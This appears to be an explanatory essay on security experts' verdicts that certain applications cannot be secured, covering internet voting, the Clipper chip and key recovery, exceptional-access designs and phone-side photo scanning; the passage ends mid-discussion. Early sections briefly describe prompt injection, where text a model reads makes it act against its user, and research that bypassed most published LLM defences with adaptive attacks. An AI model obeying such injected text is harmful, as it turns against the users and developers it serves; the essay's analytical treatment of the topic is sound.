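# Applications that security experts said could not be made secure, from key escrow to LLM agents

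## What it means to say an application cannot be made secure

An infeasibility verdict is a public judgement by security experts that no design of a given kind of application can meet its security requirements with known or foreseeable technology. Since the 1990s, experts have reached this verdict on key escrow, in which a third party holds keys that can decrypt a user's data, on internet voting, and on the software that film and music companies use to stop customers copying what they buy. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending email, and carries them out through software tools. Some experts now reach the same verdict on LLM agents that read text an attacker may have written.

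Internet voting is a recent example. In January 2026, 21 computer scientists signed a statement on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, titled *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. They wrote that "there is no known or foreseeable technology that can make it secure". They were responding to VoteSecure, a set of software components for voting by phone, but their claim covered all internet voting systems.

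A month earlier one of them, Andrew Appel, had criticised only VoteSecure, in Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project’s vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025). Developers can often answer a criticism of one product with a repair. VoteSecure's developers, Kiniry and Zimmerman, report in *An open engine for checking ballots* that outside researchers found three problems in the first releases and that later versions corrected them. Repairs can't answer the claim that no application of a given kind can be made secure, because the experts who make it attribute the problem to what the application has to do. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues made this kind of argument about government access to encryption keys in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998). They wrote that the difficulties "exist regardless of the design of the recovery systems",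 whether one centre holds the keys or many agents hold pieces of them.

One working attack shows that a product is broken, but the claim that a whole class of applications cannot be made secure needs a reason that also covers designs nobody has drawn up yet. In principle, a single good design refutes that claim, provided that both sides agree on what "good" means.

Security researchers define what "secure" means for an application with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what must be protected. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is usually either impossible or trivially easy to contradict. A locked phone may resist a thief who finds it on a train but not an intelligence agency that has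 it in a laboratory for a month, so calling the phone "secure" is neither true nor false until the attacker is specified. The paper also advises assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and lacks only replaceable secrets such as keys. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation cannot disprove a claim of insecurity, because nobody can observe that a break-in will never happen. Years without a break-in therefore do not refute the claim that all systems of some kind are insecure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and by his own argument this does not show that the password is safe. Claims about specific goals are easier to test, because people can check whether a design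 meets a stated goal. For example, "Internet voting is insecure" is close to untestable, but an inventor could try to refute the claim that "No system lets voters detect altered votes when their phones carry malware."

### Five kinds of argument

A mathematical proof is the strongest and rarest support for a claim that an application cannot be made secure. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify every computer virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, a virus writer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist. The proof does not rule out scanners that catch most viruses but sometimes err, as all commercial scanners do.

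Herley and van Oorschot write in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a deduction is certain given its assumptions, but only observation can show whether those assumptions fit the world. This limit also applies to proofs that a system is secure. Researchers formally proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, lets information flow only where its policy permits. Spectre, a processor flaw that emerged five years later, violated the proved property, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security. The proof held for a model of the machine, but the model left out something that real processors did.

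Other verdicts rest on a conflict between requirements. In an election, voters should be able to check that the system recorded their votes correctly, but they should not be able to prove to anyone else how they voted, because then they could sell their votes or be coerced. Evidence that convinces a voter tends to convince a vote buyer too. If two requirements truly contradict each other, no engineering can satisfy both, and the argument is effectively a proof that the application cannot be made secure. Often, though, meeting one requirement only makes the other harder to meet.

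Cryptographers have found a partial solution for voting. The app first produces an encrypted ballot that it cannot then change. The voter either opens the ballot for inspection and discards it, or casts it unopened. A cheating app cannot predict which ballots the voter will open, so it risks exposure if it cheats often. The Princeton CITP statement acknowledges the method but objects that most voters would find it "highly counterintuitive" and that few would bother to check. These claims about voters' behavior may well be correct, but unlike Cohen's theorem, they could in principle be disproved by trials with real voters.

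Experts may also say an application cannot be made secure because it depends on a component that nobody can trust. This is usually the endpoint, meaning the phone, computer or player at the user's end, which the system's operator does not control. If malware on a phone changes a vote after the voter has reviewed it but still displays the original choice, encryption between phone and server protects the wrong vote. An essay on internet voting in Computing Reviews advises presuming that someone other than the user controls any ordinary computer. Lear (2025), in *Alice and Bob Don’t Live Here Anymore*, quotes a standard guide for internet engineers, which calls protection against attack "extraordinarily difficult" once one of the end-systems has been compromised. The problem is worse for copy protection, because the system is meant to restrain the endpoint's owner.

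This argument rules out any design that depends on the endpoint alone. A designer can still add an independent check, such as a second device or a paper record, or hope for better endpoints. Appel and the security researcher Hilarie Orman disagreed about that hope in *You Can Publish It!*, letters in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Orman had proposed securing voters' phones with trusted hardware chips. Appel answered that such a chip only moves the voter's trust to the company that holds its signing key, and that people were still finding security holes in these chips after twenty years. Orman replied: "No research proves that online voting a priori defies security principles." Both can be right, because Appel had called online voting insecure "given any known or imminently foreseeable technology", a judgement about the state of engineering that experts have to revisit from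 time to time.

There is also the record of broken systems. One of the longest concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters, often very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be ineffective. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, which their inventors had already tried to break.

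The defenders kept losing partly because they had tested against weak attacks. A good test uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attacker as one who starts work after the defence has been completely specified and may do anything the threat model allows. Earlier attacks make a poor test because they were built to beat other defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally been reported to hold attackers to near-zero success. Some of the 12 were meant to stop prompt injection, in which content that a model reads makes it act against the wishes of its user or developer.

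Such a record is good reason to think the thirteenth defence is very unlikely to work, but it does not prove that it will fail. The record is weaker evidence against a design that works on a different principle from every defence in the sample.

The last kind of argument is about scale or governance, and holds that each part may work but nobody could run the whole system safely. Abelson and colleagues accepted that small systems for recovering lost keys are not hard to build, and that many organisations already had them. Governments wanted a much larger system that would cover nearly all encryption, across borders, and give police the keys within about two hours, day or night, without the owner's knowledge. The group judged that building this securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field", and that running it would require extraordinarily trustworthy staff. This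 kind of argument applies only to deployments of that size, and it weakens as the field gains experience. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because it depends so heavily on the experts' judgment of what large organisations can manage.

Most verdicts combine several of these. The January 2026 voting statement uses four: untrusted phones and servers, the conflict between checking votes and keeping them secret, decades of insecure systems, and a single attacker's ability to change large numbers of ballots from anywhere in the world. It offers no mathematical proof.

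### From "insecure" to "should not be used"

Every working system carries some residual risk, the risk that remains after all available defences are in place. The signatories concede that ballots marked by hand on paper "are not perfectly secure either". Imperfection alone is therefore not enough reason to refuse an application. Refusing one also requires judging how much loss is tolerable, who would bear it, and what people would use instead.

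Lear starts from the standard formula for expected loss,

EL = P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + … + PₙLₙ,

where each P is the probability of some harmful event and each L is the size of the loss it would cause. Suppose that a payment system has a 2% chance each year of a theft costing $1 million. Its expected loss is $20,000 a year. If the paper process it replaces loses $50,000 a year to errors, the insecure system is the better choice. Lear makes this comparison explicit: one has to set the expected loss from having a mechanism against the expected loss from not having it. He also separates the chance that software fails, which security experts put close to certainty over a long enough period, from the chance that a failure does any damage.

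The formula is of limited use because nobody has good figures for most of the probabilities, and some of the losses have no price. A single total also doesn't show who bears the losses. A bank can refund a customer after a theft, but it is hard to say what would compensate the losing side in a stolen election, or a person whose private messages have leaked. Lear expects policymakers and security experts to value such losses differently, and he is probably right.

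The choice of alternative matters as much. The signatories compare internet voting with paper, where large-scale fraud requires many people and usually ends in prosecution. Kiniry and Zimmerman compare it with the electronic voting that governments already allow, which in some American states includes ballots emailed or faxed by citizens overseas. They also assume that vendors will probably build more such systems whatever experts advise. A system with published code and some means of checking looks like an improvement on emailed ballots but a new risk compared with paper, so the two sides could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about what to do.

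Experts differ in how far they take this step. Abelson and colleagues left policymakers and the market to weigh benefits against costs, but insisted that the advocates of key recovery bore the burden of proof. The voting scientists took the step in full and concluded "should not be used". David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, takes a position between them. He expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk and advises that a system which cannot tolerate that risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs", which leaves the decision to be made separately for each application.

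### Three tests for a verdict

For every case, we can ask whether the experts' technical claim was right, whether people built the application anyway, and whether the predicted harm occurred. The answer to one question does not settle the others.

It is fairest to judge the technical claim against the requirements and threat model that the experts had in view at the time. Builders sometimes succeed by quietly dropping a requirement, and that kind of success does not refute the claim. A company that keeps spare copies of its own keys has a form of key recovery, but not the covert government access that Abelson and colleagues were judging. The persistence of an idea does not refute the claim either. Schneier (2026), in *Internet Voting is Too Insecure for Use in Elections*, complains that "the idea comes back again and again", which is evidence of demand but not of safety.

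Harm is the hardest of the three to assess because not all failures are visible. When copy protection fails, the film turns up online. When someone alters a vote, ballot secrecy prevents officials from asking each voter and comparing the answers with the count, and Kiniry and Zimmerman warn that voters and officials may find failures difficult to detect. Lear asks how a company would establish that a rival had stolen its marketing plans. Rare harms are also hard to measure. Herley notes that if an attack strikes one user in a million each year, showing that a countermeasure works would probably require observing millions of users for several years.

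When attacks can go undetected, the absence of known harm is weak evidence of safety. A reader of the January statement brought up Estonia, which has held binding elections online since 2005. One of the signatories replied in the comments that Estonia has long experience withstanding Russian cyberattacks, but that past success does not guarantee future success. That is also true of paper ballots, and a lack of known attacks proves neither that a system is secure nor that an attack went unnoticed. Years without a known attack are evidence of security only to the extent that an audit, a public record or an observant victim would have revealed one.

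## The Clipper chip and key recovery, 1993 to 2000

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. It used DES, a US government standard cipher, and gave the police no way to decrypt the calls. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried about criminals buying the device, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a chip to replace the DES component. AT&T recalled the first model and sold one with the NSA's chip instead. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new model at over $1,000 each.

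The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. Officials had seen three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered. They chose to promote strong encryption to which the government held spare keys. The other options were to do nothing and risk losing the ability to wiretap, or to promote weak encryption that would protect people badly.

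Clipper was voluntary, even for federal agencies. The pressure to adopt escrow came from export law, which treated encryption as a munition. Companies needed a special licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and the government offered to ease export of products with escrow.

### How the chip worked

Two Clipper phones began a call by agreeing on a session key, a secret 80-bit number for that call alone. The chips then encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed and kept secret. Other good encrypting phones did something similar, but Clipper was new in also sending the session key over the line, in a form only the government could open.

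The manufacturer gave every chip a serial number and a unique, permanent secret key called the unit key. The government split a copy of each unit key between two escrow agents, one in the Department of Commerce and one in the Treasury. To rebuild the key, police combined the two parts using exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one part began 1011 and the other 0110, the unit key began 1101. An official who saw only 1011 learned nothing about the key, because the other part could have been anything.

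At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a 16-bit checksum. A checksum is a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

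Police who wanted to listen went through these steps:

1. They recorded the call, including the access field, and opened the field with the family key to read the serial number.
2. They sent the serial number and proof of a court order to the two escrow agents, who each returned one part of the unit key.
3. They combined the parts, used the unit key to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call.

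One chip's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of a conversation. The receiving chip was designed not to decrypt anything until it received an access field it accepted as valid, so that people could not leave the field out.

### The case for escrow

Many cryptographers distrusted a cipher they could not inspect, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone would break it in the next 30 to 40 years. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so if the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993. The reviewers also found no faster attack, although they had no time for a full evaluation and relied heavily on the NSA's account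 of its own tests. They left the escrow arrangements for a later report. The findings addressed the suspicion that the cipher was weak, but the most important objections to Clipper would have applied even if the cipher were perfect.

One of the five, the Georgetown University computer scientist Dorothy Denning, became the best-known academic defender of escrow. In *Encryption and Law Enforcement*, Denning (1994) accepted that encryption protects information from illegal access but warned that it can also interfere with lawful interception. She went further in Newsday, writing that if Clipper's opponents won, all communications would be "immune from lawful interception", which would be "folly" in a world with organised crime and terrorism (reproduced on an MIT course page, *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*). Supporters could soon point to real cases. The Federalist Society's *Encryption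 Technology* cites Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and encrypted his computer files.

The government also argued that escrow would improve privacy. NIST (1994), the standards agency responsible for Clipper, pointed out that most Americans had minimal protection on their phones and that using the chip was voluntary. A Clipper phone was harder to tap illegally than an ordinary one, but AT&T had been about to sell a third option, an encrypting phone with no spare key.

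### Blaze's forged access field

The NSA gave Blaze samples of a newer escrow device, a plug-in card for encrypting email and files, and let him publish what he found. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) examined how the card forced people to send the access field. The receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could check only the checksum, not whether the encrypted session key in the field was genuine.

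A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A cheat could generate random strings and test them on his own card until one passed. Each test took Blaze about 38 milliseconds, which gave an average search time of

65,536 × 38 ms = 2,490,368 ms, or about 42 minutes.

With 60 cards working in parallel, the search would take less than 45 seconds. The receiver would accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally. Police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key.

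A 42-minute delay is too long for a phone call but hardly matters for email or stored files, and Blaze built a working file-encryption program that used the attack. The attack harmed only the wiretapper, since it did not let anyone read a user's messages.

The short checksum was a flaw in this design, not in the idea of escrow. Doubling it to 32 bits would have raised the average search time on one card from 42 minutes to about five years, and Blaze suggested a way to fit the extra bits into the existing field. He also explained that a longer checksum would not stop two cooperating people from encrypting the access field itself, or from encrypting their message with a different cipher before it reaches the chip. He doubted that any system of this type could resist every such trick and still be generally useful. That doubt does apply to the idea of escrow, but it concerns whether escrow would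 catch careful criminals and leaves open whether it would endanger everybody else.

The New York Times put the finding on its front page. NIST replied in June 1994 that the technology had met its basic design objective, and the policy continued for about three more years.

### The National Research Council's middle position

Of the 16 members of the Council's committee, 13 held security clearances. According to the executive summary, those 13 concluded that the public could debate the subject properly without classified material. The committee recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls but not abolish them.

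The National Research Council committee was less decided on escrow. It accepted that escrow could give users strong protection while preserving lawful access, and could let people who had lost their keys recover their data. It also called escrow a deliberate "potential security hole" that depended on human procedures. The committee advised against aggressive promotion for four reasons: nobody had experience of escrow on a large scale, criminals could easily get around it, a fixed solution might distort a fast-changing market, and, most important in the committee's view, nobody knew whether customers would want it. Herb Lin of the Council made the same complaint in Nextgov's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996), saying that the government had pushed standards that were "unpopular in the marketplace".

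The committee recommended that the government first try escrow on its own communications and learn from the results. That advice makes sense only if secure escrow might be possible.

### The 1997 report, premise by premise

In July 1996 the Clinton administration proposed that private companies, instead of federal agencies, should hold the keys, and it began using the term "key recovery". That October it offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys, up from 40, for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later products.

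Abelson, Anderson and nine other cryptographers and computer scientists published their report on key recovery plans in May 1997 and reissued it in June 1998. They examined the consequences of the government's requirements for fast, secret access rather than individual products.

The experts' first premise is that key recovery adds a way to get the plaintext, the readable text, that the user does not control and cannot see. Ordinarily, the text can be decrypted only with the user's own key. With key recovery, the person who has the most reason to notice misuse never learns of it. Key recovery also destroys forward secrecy. Two phones can normally delete the session key when a call ends, and afterwards nobody can decrypt a recording of the call, even by stealing the phones. Key recovery requires somebody to keep the means of decrypting it. A thief who recorded Clipper calls and obtained the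 unit key years later could have decrypted all of them.

The second premise is that storing many keys together would create a valuable target. A burglar or a foreign spy agency would spend far more effort on a company holding a million customers' keys than on any one customer, and could bribe or blackmail its staff. Splitting the keys, as Clipper did, reduces this risk. But Abelson and colleagues estimated that splitting a key in half at least doubles the recovery agent's costs, and the police still end up holding the whole key.

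The system would also have to work at a large scale, because more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might ask for keys. For every request, staff at a recovery centre would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the right key, send it securely and log what they had done, all before the two-hour deadline. If each agency made one request a year and staff mishandled one in a thousand, they would wrongly release about 17 keys a year in the United States alone. A criminal who stole a police officer's digital signature key could also forge requests for other people's keys.

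The last premise is that key recovery would be expensive. Recovery centres would need highly trained staff, software companies would have to redesign their products, and officials would have to certify and inspect everyone. The group thought the total could reach many billions of dollars and noted that nobody had yet described a business model that would cover it.

These premises differ in strength. Abelson and colleagues presented the extra path, the loss of forward secrecy and some rate of human error as unavoidable in any design that met the requirements, meaning that a system with key recovery is always less secure than the same system without it. This is close to a deduction, but it doesn't establish how much less secure the system is. Their claim about scale was only a judgement about what the field could manage in 1997. Other problems were fixable but expensive, and the group conceded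 that someone might run a particular escrow system "in a relatively secure way", at "tremendous costs to the user".

So *The Risks of Key Recovery* found only the full set of government requirements infeasible, and only with the technology of its time. Davidson (1997) circulated a press release about the report whose headline called the government's plan "Risky and Impractical". That is a fair summary of the argument, although the report expressly declined to condemn any particular proposal. A sequel followed in 2015.

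Their weakest evidence was the record of earlier failures. They cited Clipper's flaws as a sign that some hidden weakness would probably let outsiders read people's data. But Blaze's attack let users keep the police from reading their data, and it gave outsiders no access. It does support the more modest claim that even the NSA found escrow hard to design correctly.

### Why the policy ended

Customers showed little interest in Clipper. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, and by early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 phones in that product line, some without the chip. The Clipper-only model sold mainly to government customers. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sound chip, partly because software could by then encrypt at almost no cost, while Clipper required special hardware.

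Key recovery did not need a chip like Clipper, and its collapse is harder to explain. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups in early 2021 for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, which concluded that the decisive factor was the computer industry's fear of losing foreign sales. Companies argued that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers rather than buy products whose keys the US government could get. A trade association had already counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, compared with 133 American ones.

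The government could have answered this objection if other countries had also adopted escrow. But in May 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it, and in October the European Commission explicitly rejected it. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning also thought industry had perhaps played the largest role.

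Companies had meanwhile accepted the government's export deal, though some may not have intended to keep their side of it. More than fifty joined an alliance to develop key recovery. One was the encryption company RSADSI, whose chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's lives.

Civil-liberties groups probably mattered less on their own. They backed a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, in which a California judge ruled that encryption source code is speech under the First Amendment. A judge in Washington had dismissed a similar case. McConnell said the policy papers he helped send to the President never treated the lawsuits as important, but Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, considered the court rulings the main cause. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, thought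 privacy groups won because they had Silicon Valley on their side.

Jarvis and Martin judge that the security experts' technical arguments had "at most a minor impact". They note that the policy lasted about three years after Blaze's paper, which is a good reason to doubt that the paper ended it. That reasoning does not apply to the 1997 report, which appeared only months before the date they give for the policy's end. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the report "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing. Trust us." He had an interest in saying so, since his organisation had coordinated the report. Industry had funded the organisation, so the experts' arguments and the companies' lobbying were never entirely separate.

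The evidence is limited, since it comes from eleven people recalling events more than twenty years later. None of them had been an FBI official, although the FBI had championed the policy. Even so, supporters and opponents of escrow mostly agreed that foreign sales were important. Most likely, commercial pressure ended the policy and the experts made it harder to defend, so its end doesn't show that their technical claims were right. Nobody built a recovery network of the size they had warned about, so it isn't known how often one would have leaked.

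By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules, and companies could put strong encryption into mass-market products without a special licence. This tested the defenders' prediction. Blaze reported in 2011 that police had encountered encryption in six of the previous year's 3,194 legal wiretaps and had obtained the evidence every time. He explained that investigators could usually find the plaintext or the keys on some computer they could access. Baker maintained in 2021 that the NSA's warnings about criminals and terrorists had been correct, and that the consequences were only beginning to appear.

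## Government access to encrypted messages since 2015

Apple began encrypting the data on iPhones in 2011, and Google later did the same for Android. Police then encountered phones they could not open even with a court order, and messaging apps such as Signal kept the keys only on users' own phones. James Comey, the director of the FBI, said in 2014 that investigators wanted a "front door". In January 2015 the British prime minister, David Cameron, said Britain must not allow a means of communication that the authorities could never read. Both men were asking for exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data with legal authorisation.

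Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, most of whom had worked on the 1997 report about key recovery, responded to the proposals. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) called them "unworkable in practice". Neither government had published technical requirements, so the group worked out what exceptional access would involve for a worldwide messaging app and for a locked smartphone. They clearly did not expect a good design, and advised legislators to reject the idea unless somebody produced a concrete one and answered a long list of questions about it.

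### Three problems with exceptional access

The group's most precise objection, which the 1997 report had also raised, was that exceptional access would sacrifice forward secrecy. Systems with forward secrecy delete each key after use, a practice that companies were rapidly adopting by 2015 and would have to reverse. Suppose a lawyer and a client exchange messages throughout 2025 while an eavesdropper records the encrypted traffic, and in 2026 the eavesdropper steals the long-term key from the client's phone. In an older system, the eavesdropper can use that key to read every message the client received that year. With forward secrecy, the long-term key only proves the client's identity. The eavesdropper may be able to impersonate the client from then on, but can't read the 2025 messages because their keys no longer exist.

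The usual form of escrow would again expose past messages to anyone who stole a key. The sender's phone would encrypt each message key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent. A thief who stole the agent's private key in 2026 could read the lawyer's messages from 2025, along with those of every other user whose traffic somebody had recorded. Abelson and colleagues wrote that all known methods of third-party escrow had this defect. Letting the police look back one year would put a year of everybody's data at risk. Many systems also use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that it is not forged, so an agent who could read messages could also forge them.

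Exceptional access would also make systems more complicated. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test the new features, and each could interact with others to create a flaw. Police would normally use the access in secret, which would make the features harder to test.

The third problem, also carried over from 1997, was that a large store of keys attracts thieves and foreign spies. The group added that engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but the police wanted answers too quickly for that. The group thought legal jurisdiction across national borders might be the greatest obstacle. If a British company's app has users in China, must the company give the Chinese police access? Would German firms buy a product whose keys the American government held? An FBI key in every phone sold in the United States would not open the phones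 that foreign visitors bring with them.

Of the three problems, only the loss of forward secrecy follows almost by deduction, as it did in 1997. Complexity and concentration are matters of degree. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) accepted that exceptional access necessarily weakens security and that its absence necessarily hampers investigations, each to some degree, but nobody had good measurements of either effect.

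### Designs offered in reply

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, offered a concrete design for phones, called CLEAR. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) describe how it would work in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework*. Each phone encrypts a copy of its own disk key with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result. Police who have seized the phone and obtained a court order make it display the encrypted key, which they send to the manufacturer. The manufacturer decrypts it and returns the disk key. The phone then unlocks and permanently stops accepting changes to its memory. This preserves the evidence and makes secret use difficult, because the owner would get back a phone that no longer worked.

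Ozzie disputed the premise that nobody could protect such a valuable key. Manufacturers already guard the keys they use to sign software updates, and a thief with one could put malicious software on millions of phones. Critics replied that a company uses a signing key a few times a year but would need an unlocking key many times a day. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that a thief has to send malicious software to a victim's device, where somebody may notice it, but can decrypt stolen data in private.

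The computer scientist Eran Tromer found a more specific flaw. Criminals with a stolen phone could copy its encrypted disk key onto a decoy phone and arrange for the police to seize the decoy. The police would obtain a valid court order, the manufacturer would return the key, and the decoy would transmit it to the criminals. Steven Bellovin, who was at the meeting where Tromer found the attack, recalls in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that well-known cryptographers had heard Ozzie present the scheme eight months earlier and had missed the problem. Bellovin took this as evidence that there were more flaws to find. The oversight does suggest that these protocols are hard to design, but this particular flaw may be fixable. Ozzie's later patent, *Providing low risk exceptional access with verification of device possession* (2020), adds a check that whoever asks for access has the phone.

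Bellovin and colleagues had other objections that a better protocol would not remove. A suspect could install an app that encrypts data a second time, and other countries would probably demand unlocking centres on their own territory. They called CLEAR a sketch and said that turning it into a system without too much risk was possible but, to them, "not plausible". Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who also co-wrote *Keys under doormats*, rejected the complaint that experts had not tried. He explained why so few would bet on key escrow at a massive scale: "we've thought about it and we don't think it will work" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2018).

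Stefan Savage proposed a way to unlock phones without a master key in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018). The phone stores its owner's passcode in a component that the phone's software can write to but not read. Police can recover the passcode only after holding the phone for an extended period and obtaining the manufacturer's authorisation for that one device. A hacker in another country cannot recover it, nor can a border guard who takes the phone for ten minutes.

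This is a strong answer to the fear that one theft would expose everybody, because a thief would have to seize the phones one at a time. It does less to solve a problem that *Keys under doormats* raised for any such scheme, which is the difficulty of checking requests from thousands of police agencies. It also would not protect a dissident whose government had seized the phone and could order the manufacturer to cooperate.

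Savage's safeguards depend on police having the phone, so they don't work for reading messages as people send them. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that the messaging company could silently add a police officer to a group chat or call. Each participant's phone would encrypt its messages for the officer as well as the other participants, and the company would stop the phones from announcing the new member. The officer would see only messages sent after joining. Nobody would need to store keys, so messages would still have forward secrecy.

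Levy and Robinson compared their proposal for a silent listener with the clips that police once attached to phone lines. Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, praised their general principles, which included not expecting access every time and not changing the trust between a company and its users. She argued that the proposal did not meet these principles, since end-to-end encryption exists to keep out silent listeners. Hiding the listener would also require a more complicated protocol, with more room for error.

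A coalition of 47 organisations, companies and experts raised further objections to the proposal in its *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019). Some apps let two users compare a "safety number" that their phones calculate from both users' keys. An extra key would change the number, so the company would have to falsify this check. To spy on one user, it would also have to change the software on every user's phone, and a mistake in that software could expose everybody. The coalition conceded that users already have to trust the company to hand out the right keys, so a dishonest company could try to add an extra key today. But the proposal would make that weakness permanent and give companies a reason not to fix it.

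Three years after criticising Ozzie, Green helped to design a system himself. The system in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) was meant to make misuse visible even when the police and the judge were both dishonest. Earlier escrow systems relied on people to guard a key that a thief could use without leaving a trace. In this one, police cannot use a warrant until they post some information about it on a public ledger, a record that everyone can read and nobody can erase. The system also enforces fixed limits, such as a maximum number of targets.

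The sender's phone encrypts each message once for the recipient and once for the police. Let *m* be the message, *d* its details, such as sender and recipient, and *w* an active warrant. A function θ(*d*, *w*) equals 1 if the warrant covers the message and 0 if it does not. The police can compute only

*m*, if θ(*d*, *w*) = 1; nothing about *m*, if θ(*d*, *w*) = 0.

If the warrant names only the client, a message from the lawyer to someone else gives θ = 0, and even corrupt officers who hold all the police keys cannot read it.

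This works for messages sent after the police activate the warrant. Police often want older messages, for example after a terrorist attack, and here Green and colleagues reached a largely negative result. Their construction for past messages needs extractable witness encryption, which lets somebody decrypt a message by proving a statement, in this case that a valid warrant is on the ledger. Cryptographers doubt that a general version of this tool can exist. Green and colleagues proved that any system giving accountable access to past messages would yield at least a specialised version of it. They wrote of the "cryptographic implausibility" of such systems and suggested that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

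They stressed that they were not proposing their scheme for deployment. Even for future messages, the scheme exposes abuse but does not prevent it, and criminals could encrypt their messages separately beforehand. In *More on the Going Dark Debate*, Schneier (2016) reproduces a checklist in which the *Keys under doormats* group warns against judging a system by its abstract algorithm alone. A real version would also depend on phones, courts and police offices, which the proof does not cover.

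### Whether the verdict is a law of physics

Lear objects to the slogan, which some people call a law of physics, that nobody can give keys to the good guys without also giving them to the bad guys. He lists nine research designs from 2014 to 2024, including Savage's, and argues that a single counterexample would damage the credibility of experts who call all exceptional access catastrophic. He considers the problems that *Keys under doormats* describes real but possibly surmountable, and worries that security experts are repeating outdated claims.

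He is right about the slogan, which treats every design as if it held a master key, although Savage's does not. But Lear takes no position on the quality of the nine designs and thinks that probably none fully meets the needs of the police, partly because nobody has stated those needs precisely. So far, each of the more convincing designs leaves out something the police asked for. Savage's leaves out remote access, and GCHQ's design and the practical version from Green's group leave out access to past messages. The 2015 verdict therefore looks strongest against fast, secret access to everything, and weaker against a narrow power to open phones that police have already seized.

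Even if cryptographers solved the security problem, people could still object to the surveillance itself. Monteiro (2026) argues in *Security Is Not Enough* that critics who treat privacy only as a kind of security would have few objections to a system that kept hackers out. Arguing that secure access is infeasible also gives governments a reason to fund more research, which arguing for a right to private conversation does not.

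### Scanning on the user's phone

In 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos against a list of known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Technology companies had run such checks on their own servers for years, but a server cannot inspect a photo that arrives encrypted. Checking on the phone required no spare keys, because the phone holds the unencrypted original.

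The check uses a perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or brightens a picture. Apple called its version NeuralHash and said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was below one in a trillion per year. Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, considers that figure disproved when someone is trying to cause errors. Researchers have made innocent-looking pictures whose codes match those of unrelated images, so an attacker could send one to a victim to frame them. Small changes can also let a prohibited picture escape detection.

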